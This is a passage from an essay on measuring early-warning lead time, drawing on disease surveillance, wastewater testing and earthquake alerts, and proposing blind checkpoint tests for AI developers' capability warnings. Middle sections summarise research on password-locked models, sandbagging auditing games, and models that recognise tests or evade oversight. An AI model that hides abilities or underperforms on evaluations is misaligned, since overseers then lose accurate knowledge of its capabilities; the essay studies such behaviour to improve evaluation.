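Kluberg and colleagues also showed how easy it is to give a new rule too much credit. WHO's revised health regulations, which require countries to strengthen their disease surveillance, took effect in June 2007. The daily chance of discovering a still-unnoticed outbreak was 1.84 times as high after that date as before. But when the researchers divided the data at other years, the largest difference came from June 2005, two years before the regulations applied. Some countries may have prepared early, or the improvement may have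 had other causes. If an AI developer says that a new testing policy has sped up its warnings, outsiders could check the claim the same way, by comparing warning times before and after other dates.

### A target for every step

In 2021, Tom Frieden and colleagues proposed a target for these delays, called 7-1-7. The goal is to detect every suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify public health authorities within 1 day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within 7 days of notification. These actions include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and beginning control measures in the affected community.

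Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied the target to 41 events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials reconstructed the dates from outbreak reports, then met for a day in each country to check them and discuss what had caused the delays. The target was met for detection in 22 events (54 percent), for notification in 29 (71 percent) and for response in 20 (49 percent). Only 11 events (27 percent) met all three.

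One event went undetected for 157 days, and results varied greatly with the type of event. The medians alone would have made performance look much better, because they were close to the target at every step: six days for detection, zero for notification and eight for response.

| Type of event | Events | Median days to detect | Median days to complete early response | Met all three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
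| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 11 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases | 10 | 16 | 31 | 0 |
| Respiratory diseases | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Diseases from food or water | 5 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Diseases spread by insects and similar carriers | 5 | 38 | 4 | 1 |
| Other events | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| All | 41 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

Health workers typically found food and water outbreaks within a day, but the early response took more than two weeks. For diseases spread by insects, detection took over a month, but the response was quick once it started. Better surveillance would therefore help a great deal with insect-borne diseases but little with food and water outbreaks. Averaging an AI developer's warnings about biology, hacking and automated research could hide similar differences.

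Usable lead time depends on when the response is completed, not when it begins. Officials took the first action within a day of notification in 80 percent of events, but they completed all seven actions within a week in fewer than half. An AI developer that announces it has "begun" strengthening its security has therefore not yet given the date needed to measure lead time.

Dating each step can also show where to spend money. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease, and the most common obstacle to response was a lack of readily available resources. Bochner and colleagues cite an earlier study from Nigeria, where a standing fund for outbreak investigations cut the median time to respond from six days to two.

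The percentages are less trustworthy. The countries chose events that had usable records and seemed to represent their risks, so the 41 events are not a random sample. The officials who supplied the dates were responsible for the detection and response that the study assessed, and Bochner and some of his co-authors had helped propose the target. Where the date of a response action was missing, the researchers used the latest date they had, which could make a slow response look quicker.

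WHO has since included the target in the programme of work it published in 2025, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of the target's use in Thailand. One benefit of the target is a shared set of definitions. Bochner and colleagues noted that earlier studies of delays had no standard definitions for their dates, so nobody could compare or pool the results.

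### Two leads that shrank

Each delay so far comes from a single system. A claim that a new system gives earlier warning than an old one depends on a date from each, and the choice of dates can produce most of the difference in warning time.

In 2009, researchers at Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in *Nature* that the volume of certain Google searches closely tracked visits to doctors for flu-like illness. The CDC took one to two weeks to publish its figures, while Google's public service, Google Flu Trends, could produce an estimate in about a day. The estimates came out before the official reports but gave no warning before people fell ill, since people were searching because they or their relatives were already sick.

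Google Flu Trends later missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, found that the service's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. It also found that a much simpler method, projecting the CDC's weeks-old figures forward, estimated current flu levels more accurately than Google's service did. Combining the two worked better still, so the search data did contain some information, but far less than the original comparison suggested.

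An AI developer's tests need a similar baseline. If extrapolating from the public scores of its earlier models would have predicted the same date, the tests added no warning, though they may be useful for other reasons.

COVID-19 provides a clearer example. Infected people shed the virus in their stool, sometimes before they have symptoms, so sewage might reveal an outbreak before clinics do. In spring 2020, a team at Yale University sampled sludge daily at a treatment plant serving about 200,000 people around New Haven, Connecticut. In the first version of their study, posted that May, the amount of virus in the sludge peaked on 9 April, three days before hospital admissions and seven days before reported cases. The team described the sludge as a leading indicator by those margins.

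When the study appeared in *Nature Biotechnology* that September as *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics*, Peccia, Zulli, Brackney and colleagues (2020) had another month of samples and more detailed data on patients. They now estimated how strongly each day's cases and admissions were related to the virus in the sludge on earlier days. The sludge was 1 to 4 days ahead of hospital admissions and 6 to 8 days ahead of positive tests dated by when they were reported. But it was only 0 to 2 days ahead of positive tests dated by when the patient gave the sample, and possibly a day behind. They concluded that the sludge was not a leading indicator when tests were dated by sample collection.

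The original seven-day lead held up, but most of it turned out to be the time that patients waited for their test results. The comparison left out the sludge's own delay, because the team froze its samples for later analysis and dated each one by the day it was collected. Peccia and colleagues acknowledged that a town would get the benefit only if it analysed and reported its sewage on the day of collection.

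A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of dates matters. In one town, the number of people falling ill peaks on 2 April. The number of swabs taken that will test positive peaks on 4 April, and the clinics report those results on 11 April. Virus in the sewage also peaks in the sample of 4 April, and the laboratory publishes that result on 7 April.

| Date used for patients | Peak | Sewage lead by sampling date | Sewage lead by publication date |
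|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms begin | 2 April | −2 days | −5 days |
| Clinic takes the swab | 4 April | 0 days | −3 days |
| Clinic reports the result | 11 April | 7 days | 4 days |

Depending on which dates are compared, the sewage data for the same outbreak can lead by as much as a week or lag by as much as five days. A health official who wants to know which source she would have heard from first should compare the two publication dates, which put the sewage data four days ahead. If she wants to know whether she would have heard before most people fell ill, the sewage data came five days too late. The four-day lead also depends on how quickly the clinics report. If they began to report results within two days, their peak would be public on 6 April, a day before the sewage peak.

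Even the four days are an overestimate, because nobody can recognise a peak on the day it happens. The curves in the first version of the New Haven study were smoothed averages of the daily measurements, drawn after the outbreak had subsided. An official watching the figures in early April would have needed several more days to be sure they were falling.

Bibby, Bivins and colleagues (2021), in *Making waves*, estimated how far sewage testing could plausibly lead clinical testing where anyone can get a clinical test on demand and a quick result. Their estimates ranged from six days behind to four days ahead. The lead grows where clinical tests are scarce or slow, and they asked researchers who report early detection to make clear whether slow testing is the reason. Olesen, Imakaev and Duvallet (2021), in *Defining the lead time of wastewater-based epidemiology for COVID-19*, argued that the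 meaning of a lead depends on whether the sewage data are used to detect the disease, estimate how much of it there is, or spot a rapid change in new infections. Testing at a treatment plant might well detect a town's first cases before any clinic does and still be no faster at showing a peak.

Existing advice has not settled how to date outbreaks. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning of COVID-19 Infection Dynamics*, from May 2026, cites wastewater leads of roughly 1 to 28 days over reported cases. Differences between places and methods could explain some of that range, as could differences in the dates researchers chose.

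The same error would be easy to make with AI. Suppose a developer flags a hacking ability in one of its models in May, and outside researchers publish a demonstration of the same ability in September. The four months between those dates could overstate the warning, because the researchers may have done the work in June and the model may have had the ability since February. As with the clinics in New Haven, a delay in publishing makes the warning look longer.

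### Did high preparedness scores mean fast detection?

Collecting dates is slow, and governments had hoped to judge their readiness without waiting for outbreaks. Before 2020, they had two main ways to do this. In a Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a country volunteers to be assessed in 19 technical areas, and outside experts validate the assessment. The Global Health Security Index uses public information to score 195 countries out of 100. Its first edition, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first with 83.5.

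COVID-19 tested both scores within months. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, looked at the 26 countries that had reported a case imported from China by 20 February 2020. The countries that the index rated most prepared found their first case a median of 26 days after the end of December, compared with 30 days for the middle group and 27 for the two countries rated least prepared. A country's exposure to infected air travellers from China predicted the timing much better than either score. Neither score helped predict deaths per million people up to July, and countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths.

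The detection result is weaker than it looks, because Haider and colleagues did not know when the first infected traveller landed in each country and counted from 31 December for all of them. A country that reported its first case late may have been slow to detect it, or the first infected traveller may have arrived late.

The main reply was that counts of COVID-19 deaths would make well-prepared countries look worse than they were. Countries with good laboratories count more of their COVID-19 deaths, and rich countries have more old people, who are much more likely to die of the disease. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) therefore used estimates of excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number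 of people who would have died if COVID-19 had killed each age group at the American rate.

Before the adjustment for age, higher index scores were associated with slightly higher excess mortality across 183 countries (a correlation of 0.11). After it, they were associated with lower excess mortality (−0.39), and this link remained when the researchers allowed for national income. But the link did not appear with excess-death estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, which the researchers said relied more heavily on reported deaths. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out during the pandemic, though the researchers also checked the 2019 edition. Two of the paper's authors, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, wrote the 2021 edition.

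The date of the comparison matters as well. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among large European Union countries and the United Kingdom, better-prepared countries had higher death rates early in the pandemic. By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it had reversed. The early critics judged the scores when the virus had reached some countries much sooner than others.

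The scores may partly measure wealth and good government. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, government effectiveness had the strongest correlation with lower mortality (−0.60). The correlation for real-time surveillance and reporting, which is much closer to early warning, was −0.12 and could easily have been chance. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021, but that the link mostly lost statistical significance within the groups of advanced and emerging economies. However, smaller groups make any link harder to detect, and early detection was one of only two parts of the index significantly linked to lower mortality in 2021.

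Calling the scores worthless, as some people did in 2020, was probably too harsh. But the evidence for them is about deaths over months or years, and it doesn't show that a high score means outbreaks are flagged quickly. This is a reason to be cautious about judging an AI developer's warning system by its published safety policy or by an outside rating of its procedures.

### What the same method could show about AI

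An AI developer could keep the kind of record that 7-1-7 requires. For each flagged capability, the record would give the dates when the capability became measurable, when it was tested, when it was flagged, and when the safeguards were complete. An outsider could then see how long each step took, and whether the safeguards were ready before the model reached the danger threshold or before the public could use it.

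Asking for the dates in advance would help. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* reports that officials in South Sudan tried to apply the target to 25 outbreaks from before August 2023, when the country adopted it. They had some data for only nine of these outbreaks and a full set of dates for two. After adoption, they had a full set for seven of nine outbreaks. AI developers that write down the dates only when someone asks for them will probably have similar gaps.

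The hardest date to establish is when the capability became measurable. AI developers can make this easier by saving copies of a model at different points in its training, much as the Yale team froze its sludge. If better prompting later brings out a dangerous ability in a copy from March, and the developer gave no warning until June, the warning was about three months late. Outsiders can also retest models whose weights are public. Retesting will still miss any ability that the newer methods fail to bring out.

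Such a record also omits false alarms unless somebody counts them separately. South Sudan logged 414,057 alerts after adopting the 7-1-7 target and confirmed nine outbreaks. Although many of the alerts will have concerned real but smaller problems, 7-1-7 measures delays only for the confirmed outbreaks.

The most serious gap is the outbreaks that nobody finds. *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states* reports that cholera is heavily under-recorded. Suppose a country has ten outbreaks and discovers six of them, after 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 12 days. The recorded median delay is six days, with 67 percent found within a week. Across all ten outbreaks, the median is 10.5 days, and only 40 percent are found within a week. If surveillance got worse and also missed the two slowest of the six, the recorded median would improve to 4.5 days, just as the average lag in Bova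 and colleagues' calculation improved when the tests got worse.

This problem is worse for recent events. A record compiled today of models released in the past six months can't include a dangerous ability that takes a year to discover, so the newest warnings will tend to look the fastest. Most of the models that matter are recent, so this could affect much of any record of AI warnings. Waiting would let investigators add the slow discoveries, but they can't tell from dates how many abilities will never be found. To estimate that number, they need events they know about independently of the warning system, which is why some surveillance researchers plant artificial outbreaks in their own data.

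## Planting known signals to see whether the alarm goes off

One way to test an outbreak alarm is to add a made-up outbreak to the data without telling the people monitoring it. Whoever made it up knows exactly when it began and how large it was, so they can measure how many days the alarm takes to go off, if it goes off at all. AI researchers have borrowed the idea by building models with a hidden ability and seeing whether testers can find it. So far they have used it mostly to study elicitation, but an outside body could also use it to measure lead time.

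### Outbreaks added to real data

In the early 2000s, American health departments began looking for signs of a bioterrorist attack in data that arrive before any diagnosis, such as drug sales, school absences and symptoms reported in emergency departments. There had been too few attacks to show whether this worked, so *Measuring outbreak-detection performance by using controlled feature set simulations* (2004) described "semisynthetic" data for testing it, made by adding an artificial outbreak to real background data. The real background matters because the hard part is telling an outbreak from the ordinary ups and downs of illness in a region.

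Suppose an emergency department treats about 20 people a day for stomach complaints. A researcher takes last year's records, adds 2 patients on 10 March, 4 on 11 March, 7 on 12 March and 11 on 13 March, and feeds the records to the monitoring program one day at a time. If the alarm goes off on 13 March, the delay is three days. She can repeat this with hundreds of start dates, and with smaller and smaller outbreaks until the program starts to miss them. In *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) used artificially added data to study four changes to the algorithms of BioSense, a national US surveillance system.

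In the CDC's 2004 *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues recommended that evaluators add simulated outbreaks to historical data whenever possible, but warned that simulations can't match the variety and unpredictability of real events. They treated the absence of an alarm as reassuring only if the system had already detected outbreaks of the same type and size as those officials want to rule out. AI developers often report that a model has not reached a danger threshold. By the CDC's standard, this is reassuring only if the same tests have detected an ability of that kind and size in a model that had it.

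The framework divides the time from a patient's exposure to the public health response into ten milestones. A simulated outbreak added to a health department's database starts at about the sixth, so the test leaves out the time it takes for people to fall ill, see a doctor and have their cases recorded. The test also often ends at the alarm, before anyone has decided to investigate. The measured delay will therefore be shorter than the real one. A planted test of an AI developer would have the same fault if it covered the test scores but not the people who interpret them.

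### Plotting delay against false alarms

A monitoring program can nearly always sound the alarm sooner by sounding it more often, so a detection delay means little without its false-alarm rate. Fawcett and Provost (1999) introduced the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve, which shows both, in *Activity Monitoring*. It has been used to detect telephone fraud, where a thief keeps making calls until the fraud is detected. In a talk with the same title, Provost (2001) stressed that late alarms are worth less than early ones and that evaluators should count false alarms per unit of time.

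In an invented example, a program sounds an alarm when daily visits for stomach complaints pass a threshold. A researcher tests three thresholds on 12 weeks of data without an outbreak, then on five planted outbreaks.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms in 12 quiet weeks | Delay for each outbreak, in days | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 visits | 12 (one a week) | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1 day |
| 25 visits | 4 (one every three weeks) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 3 days |
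| 30 visits | 2 (one every six weeks) | 2, 4, 5, missed, missed | 5 days |

Each row gives one point on the curve, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the median delay on the vertical. The curve slopes downwards because allowing more false alarms shortens the delay. A second program is better if its curve is lower at the false-alarm rates the health department can accept. The department would learn very little from comparing one program's delay at one false alarm a week with another's at one every six weeks.

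The median in the last row treats the two missed outbreaks as infinitely late. Leaving them out would cut the median from five days to four and make the program look faster than it is. A median, unlike an average, can include infinite delays as long as the program catches more than half of the outbreaks.

The same plot would work for an AI developer, with lead time on the vertical axis and false flags per year on the horizontal. It would show whether a developer got its long lead times by flagging every model.

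### Real outbreaks with the dates withheld

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran one of the more careful blind tests of outbreak alarms in a programme called Bio-ALIRT. The first round, in 2002, used a wholly simulated city. In the second, in 2003, the organisers used real outbreaks and kept the dates secret. *Bio-ALIRT Biosurveillance Detection Algorithm Evaluation*, by Siegrist and Pavlin, describes how it worked.

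The organisers collected 23 months of anonymous records from five American cities, covering military clinic visits, civilian doctor visits and military prescriptions. A group of doctors and epidemiologists, who took no part in the competing teams' detection task, looked for outbreaks of respiratory and stomach illness. For each outbreak they agreed on four dates: the start, the day they would have expected health officials to declare an outbreak, the peak and the end. The competing teams received 14 months of data for practice, with two outbreaks marked, and then nine months with none marked. They had to submit a number for how likely an outbreak was in each city on each day.

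The organisers scored 15 outbreaks at false-alarm rates of one every two, four and six weeks. An alarm counted only if it came before the day officials would have noticed the outbreak anyway. The best algorithms found all the outbreaks. At one false alarm every two weeks, they often flagged the day the experts had chosen as the start, and they were on average more than 18 days ahead of the expected official declaration.

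These results are probably too favourable. The experts found the outbreaks by studying the same records that the algorithms would search, with some help from a simple detection program, so "all the outbreaks" leaves out any that were too faint to show up in the records. Nobody checked with the local health authorities whether the outbreaks had happened. The 18 days depend on the experts' guess about when officials would have acted. The teams also had all nine months of data from the start and were trusted to work through it day by day. Siegrist and Pavlin acknowledged most of these problems, and said they had too few outbreaks to tell whether any algorithm was better than another.

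Planting artificial outbreaks would have fixed some of these problems, because the organisers would have known each outbreak's start date and size and could have planted as many as they liked. But they used real outbreaks because someone designing an artificial one may unknowingly give it a shape that is easy for the algorithms to detect.

### Models with a hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) brought planted signals to AI testing. They trained language models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and to perform like a much weaker model when it didn't. From the score with the password, they knew how well each model could do the task, which testers usually don't know. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, as a tester who didn't know about it would have to.

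Further training on good examples worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on examples from one subject often unlocked the others too. Mediocre examples worked less well, and adding more of them didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which had used examples written by an earlier Claude model.

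They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the ability in programming but did poorly in mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward. This is worrying for dangerous-capability evaluations because if a model can do something that no human expert can demonstrate, testers will have no good examples and will have to rely on reinforcement learning, the less dependable method.

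In those experiments, the researchers knew which models had a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means concealing one's true ability. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two that underperformed on certain tests and three that were honest. A second team of the same size had to work out which were which, and a referee enforced the rules and judged the answers. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with its password than without it, which showed that it had the ability. The honest models could have harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to penalize a team that treated any odd behavior as sandbagging.

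With 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, the testers classified one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Guessing by coin toss would get 2.5 right on average.

The elicitation results were much better. Training on one correct answer to a question from the test itself restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Some of the honest models improved as well, so the training didn't establish which models were sandbagging. But a developer that measures a model's full ability can warn in time without learning why the first score was low.

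Taylor and colleagues gave no detection rate because they had one team of testers and only ten models, five of which were in an easier practice round. Both sandbagging models in the main round came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers. Advice on a long biological project has no such answer key, and even one correct example may be hard to write.

### How much stronger elicitation adds

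Researchers plant abilities in a model to check whether testers can recover a known amount of performance. They compare the same model's scores under weak and strong elicitation to see how much performance testers typically miss.

In an early estimate, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) expressed the gain from each technique as the increase in training compute that would have improved the score by the same amount. Most of the techniques it reviewed matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. A fivefold gain that the testers had not allowed for would shrink a 6x safety buffer to 1.2x. The estimates came from published benchmark results rather than new experiments, and the techniques suited different tasks, so a developer can't simply multiply the gains together.

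According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that on some tasks requiring a model to act by itself, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2 percent with heavy elicitation. An alarm set to go off at 50 percent would have done so only with heavy elicitation.

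The gap may also be growing. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and varied the limit on how many tokens, or fragments of text, each model could use. Their limits were 10 to 1,000 times as high as usual on the five benchmarks outside hacking, and models could submit an answer repeatedly. Scores rose substantially on hacking tasks, difficult mathematics and several other benchmarks, but much less on some. Newer models usually scored higher at the high limits, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

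A developer that keeps the same token limit from year to year, perhaps for consistency, may get less warning time. If newer models make better use of long runs, the fixed limit hides more of their ability with each generation, and the warning comes later and later relative to what the models can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. They regard their own results as a lower bound, since they used only simple, general techniques. In some runs, though, including all those on hacking tasks, the models were told whether an answer was right, which a real attacker might not be able to tell them.

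Developers give elicitation some space in their reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about a page on elicitation in general, plus sections in its chapters on cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company allows a safety margin for uncertainty, including the limits of its evaluations, when it decides whether a model may have reached a danger threshold. A planted ability would help show whether such a margin is large enough. If testers recover 70 percent of what the builders know is there, the margin has to cover at least the missing 30 percent.

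### Models that recognise a test

Weak elicitation is an unintentional error by the testers, but a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or underperform on purpose. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models already have many of the abilities this would require, though they thought models at the time were unlikely to escape even basic monitoring. Even without scheming, a model may score low on a test while still having a dangerous ability, because training meant to remove the ability may only have hidden it.

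Google's main argument that its models don't deliberately underperform has been that they aren't capable enough to get away with it. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* describes tests of two abilities that its researchers consider prerequisites for scheming: working out and using facts about one's own situation, and getting around oversight. They argue that a model that fails these tests very likely couldn't scheme successfully in real use. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges for the first ability and 1 of 4 for the second. Google called this work exploratory and had not tied the results to any explicit rule about acceptable risk.

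A model has to be fairly capable before it can fake a low score convincingly, so the argument that a model is too weak to do this was strongest for clearly weak models. It gets weaker as models improve, and it relies on capability tests that could themselves understate what a model can do. By October 2026, the Gemini 4 Argon report had a section of less than a page headed "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The chapters on cyber attacks and manipulation have no section under that heading, although they may cover the problem elsewhere.

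Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on correct answers from the test itself to remove any sandbagging. They don't claim this would work on a model that hid its abilities for reasons of its own. Their sandbagging models were trained to follow a simple rule, and a model that reasoned about what to hide might be easier or harder to catch.

### A blind test of the warning itself

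All these experiments measure whether testers can find an ability that a model already has. The early-warning claim is about timing, so to check it, an outside body would need a model whose ability rises over time. It could train one on a harmless skill, such as repairing programs in an invented programming language. Because the language is new, the model can't have learned it from the internet, and the builders control when the ability begins and how fast it grows. They would save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at each stage of training.

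| Group | Task | What it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Builders, from the outside body | Train the models and establish each checkpoint's true score | Everything |
| The developer's evaluation team | Test each checkpoint with its usual methods | A list of 20 possible skills and the thresholds for each |
| The developer's decision-makers | Decide whether to raise the flag | What the evaluation team reports |
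| Referee | Keeps the answers, enforces deadlines and scores the result | Everything |

The builders measure the true score with every advantage they have, including knowledge of how they trained the model. The evaluation team receives a new checkpoint every 30 days and must deliver a decision before the next one arrives. Nobody at the developer who takes part in the testing or the decision knows whether any skill is rising, which one, or how fast. Some series of checkpoints should show no rise, so that the referee can count false alarms. If possible, the checkpoints should go into the same queue as the developer's ordinary work, because people tend to try harder when they know they're being watched.

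The referee records when each checkpoint arrived, when the team tested it, what score it got, how much effort went into elicitation, and when the decision-makers raised a flag. In this invented run, the alert threshold is 30 percent of programs repaired and the danger threshold is 60 percent.

| Day | True score | Team's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 5% | No flag |
| 30 | 13% | 9% | No flag |
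| 60 | 22% | 15% | No flag |
| 90 | 34% | 23% | No flag |
| 120 | 47% | 33% | Flag on day 128 |
| 150 | 61% | 44% | Already flagged |

The lead time is 150 − 128 = 22 days. If the team had brought out the model's full ability, the score would have passed the alert threshold on day 90, and with the same eight days to test and decide, the team would have raised the flag on day 98. Weak elicitation therefore shortened the lead time by 30 days, from 52 to 22. The developer could not see this in its own records, which would show the model still some way below the danger threshold on day 150.

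The developer should commit to a claim before the test starts. Suppose it claims that it will flag at least nine in ten rising series 45 days or more before the danger threshold, and that it will flag no more than one in ten flat series. The outside body prepares ten rising series and five flat ones. If the claim were true, six or fewer timely flags out of ten would happen only about 1 percent of the time, and three or more false alarms out of five less than 1 percent of the time. Either result would be strong evidence against the claim. Ten timely flags out of ten would support the claim, but less strongly, because a team that gives timely warning 75 percent of the time would still get that score about once in 18 attempts.

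That arithmetic holds only if the series are independent. If the ten are too alike, one blind spot in the team's methods could spoil the results for all of them, so the builders should vary the skill, the speed and the training, and include at least one sudden jump. Fifteen series of six checkpoints also require 90 rounds of testing, a heavy load for a team that has real models to test. Even so, ten crossings in half a year would provide far more evidence than a developer's real models can.

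AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* asked companies for better elicitation and "some hard accountability", while admitting that both were costly. A blind test would provide some of both. It would not show whether the developer had set its danger thresholds correctly, because the test task, repairing programs in an invented language, is harmless.

### Whether planted abilities resemble natural ones

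The main objection to any such test is that a planted ability may be easier to find than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that their models followed a simple rule, whereas a real model's ability might depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained the models specifically to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to bring out. In a small experiment, models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned to hide it afterwards, though still not many.

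*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that if a planted ability is trivial to recover, success shows that the plant was weak and is little evidence that the method is strong. It notes that both prompting and further training easily recovered the abilities of earlier password-locked models. Its researchers built models that are more resistant to both, and they insist on proof that the ability is still present, since otherwise testers might be searching for something that no longer exists.

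A planted ability can also be too hard to find. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, the preparers were trying to defeat the testers. A developer whose models acquired their abilities in the ordinary way faces no such opponent, so if it failed the test, it could fairly object that the test posed a problem it would never encounter.

I find the objection persuasive against a single planted test, but less so against a graded set. If the team misses an ability that one correct example would have unlocked, it would probably miss natural abilities too, because they are unlikely to be easier to find. Finding a well-hidden ability is evidence that the team would also find natural ones. Only results between these extremes are hard to interpret, and the builders can narrow that range by mixing the skill into training from the start instead of adding it at the end. In the checkpoint test, the ability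 only has to grow, as real abilities do, and the team has to notice it in time, so the builders don't have to hide it.

The outside body could also follow Bio-ALIRT in using abilities that arose naturally, with the dates withheld. Developers have old checkpoints of models that were found, months later, to be better at something than the first tests had shown. A new team could test those checkpoints in order without knowing the later findings, and the referee could compare the team's flags with the dates that later work established. The team would have to use only the methods available when the model was new, or it would be measuring how much elicitation has improved since. Finding testers who haven't already heard about the ability may be the hardest part.

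## Scoring earthquake warnings alert by alert

Earthquakes are common enough for seismologists to test warning systems on real events. Researchers testing outbreak alarms plant signals in the data because real attacks are too rare. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's phone-based system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. Seismometers record when the shaking reached each place, so seismologists can check the warnings town by town.

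### From the first wave to the phone

A warning system first detects P waves, which travel at about 6 kilometres a second. Most of the strong shaking comes with the slower S waves, which travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second.

Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, worked out how quickly a system could have warned people in Türkiye on 6 February 2023, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and 7.5 struck nine hours apart. They replayed the recordings through EPIC, a program used by ShakeAlert, the warning system for the US West Coast. They then added realistic delivery delays, based on data from a phone app called MyShake. For the first earthquake, the steps were:

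1. P waves reach the nearest sensors, and EPIC waits until at least four stations have picked up the same event.
2. EPIC estimates the location and magnitude from up to four seconds of data per station. Its first estimate came 4.6 seconds after the earthquake began.
3. The system forecasts the shaking in the surrounding area and issues an alert wherever the forecast passes the alert threshold.
4. The app's servers send the alert to phones. Delays of a few seconds are common, they tend to grow with the number of phones, and some phones wait much longer.

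The warning time is the time between sending the alert and the arrival of the S waves, minus the delivery time. If delivery takes one second, phones sound the alert 5.6 seconds after the earthquake begins. By then the S waves, moving at 3.5 kilometres per second, have travelled about 20 kilometres, and anyone within that distance gets the alert too late. Marcou and colleagues put the radius of this late-alert zone at 15 to 20 kilometres.

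Stations were sparser around the second earthquake, so the first alert took 10.4 seconds. The same calculation gives a radius of 40 kilometres. In the simulation, about 30 percent of the alerts to people who experienced severe shaking arrived late.

### Four possible outcomes

Developers of earthquake warning systems have usually reported how accurately their systems estimate magnitude and location. The seismologist Men-Andrin Meier argued in 2017 that these figures don't directly show whether the alerts are useful. He proposed scoring a system by whether it identifies in time the places where shaking will pass a level that matters to the user.

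That level is an intensity, which measures shaking at one place, whereas magnitude measures the size of the whole earthquake. On the scale used in the United States, 4 is light shaking, 6 is strong and 8 is severe. For each site, the scorer compares when the alert arrived with when a nearby instrument recorded shaking above the chosen intensity. Here is an invented earthquake, scored at intensity 6, with times in seconds from its start.

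| Distance of town | Alert arrives | Shaking passes intensity 6 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 km | 6 | 4 | Late by 2 seconds |
| 45 km | 7 | 13 | Timely, by 6 seconds |
| 110 km | 8 | 31 | Timely, by 23 seconds |
| 150 km | 9 | Never | False alarm |
| 170 km | No alert | 49 | Miss |
| 300 km | No alert | Never | Correctly left alone |

Four towns had strong shaking and two got a timely alert, so the hit rate is 50 percent. One of the four alerts was a false alarm. Getting under cover takes a median of nine seconds, so only the town at 110 kilometres had any usable lead time. Counting late alerts separately from other misses helps because the two need different fixes. Faster detection would help the town at 12 kilometres, while the town at 170 kilometres needed a better forecast or a lower alert threshold.

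*How often can Earthquake Early Warning systems alert sites with high intensity ground motion?* (Meier, Kodera and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of scoring to 219 Japanese earthquakes. Three warning programs run on the recordings gave broadly similar results. Most sites with shaking of intensity 5 to 6 could have had at least a few seconds of warning. In shallow crustal earthquakes, about half of those sites could have had more than five seconds.

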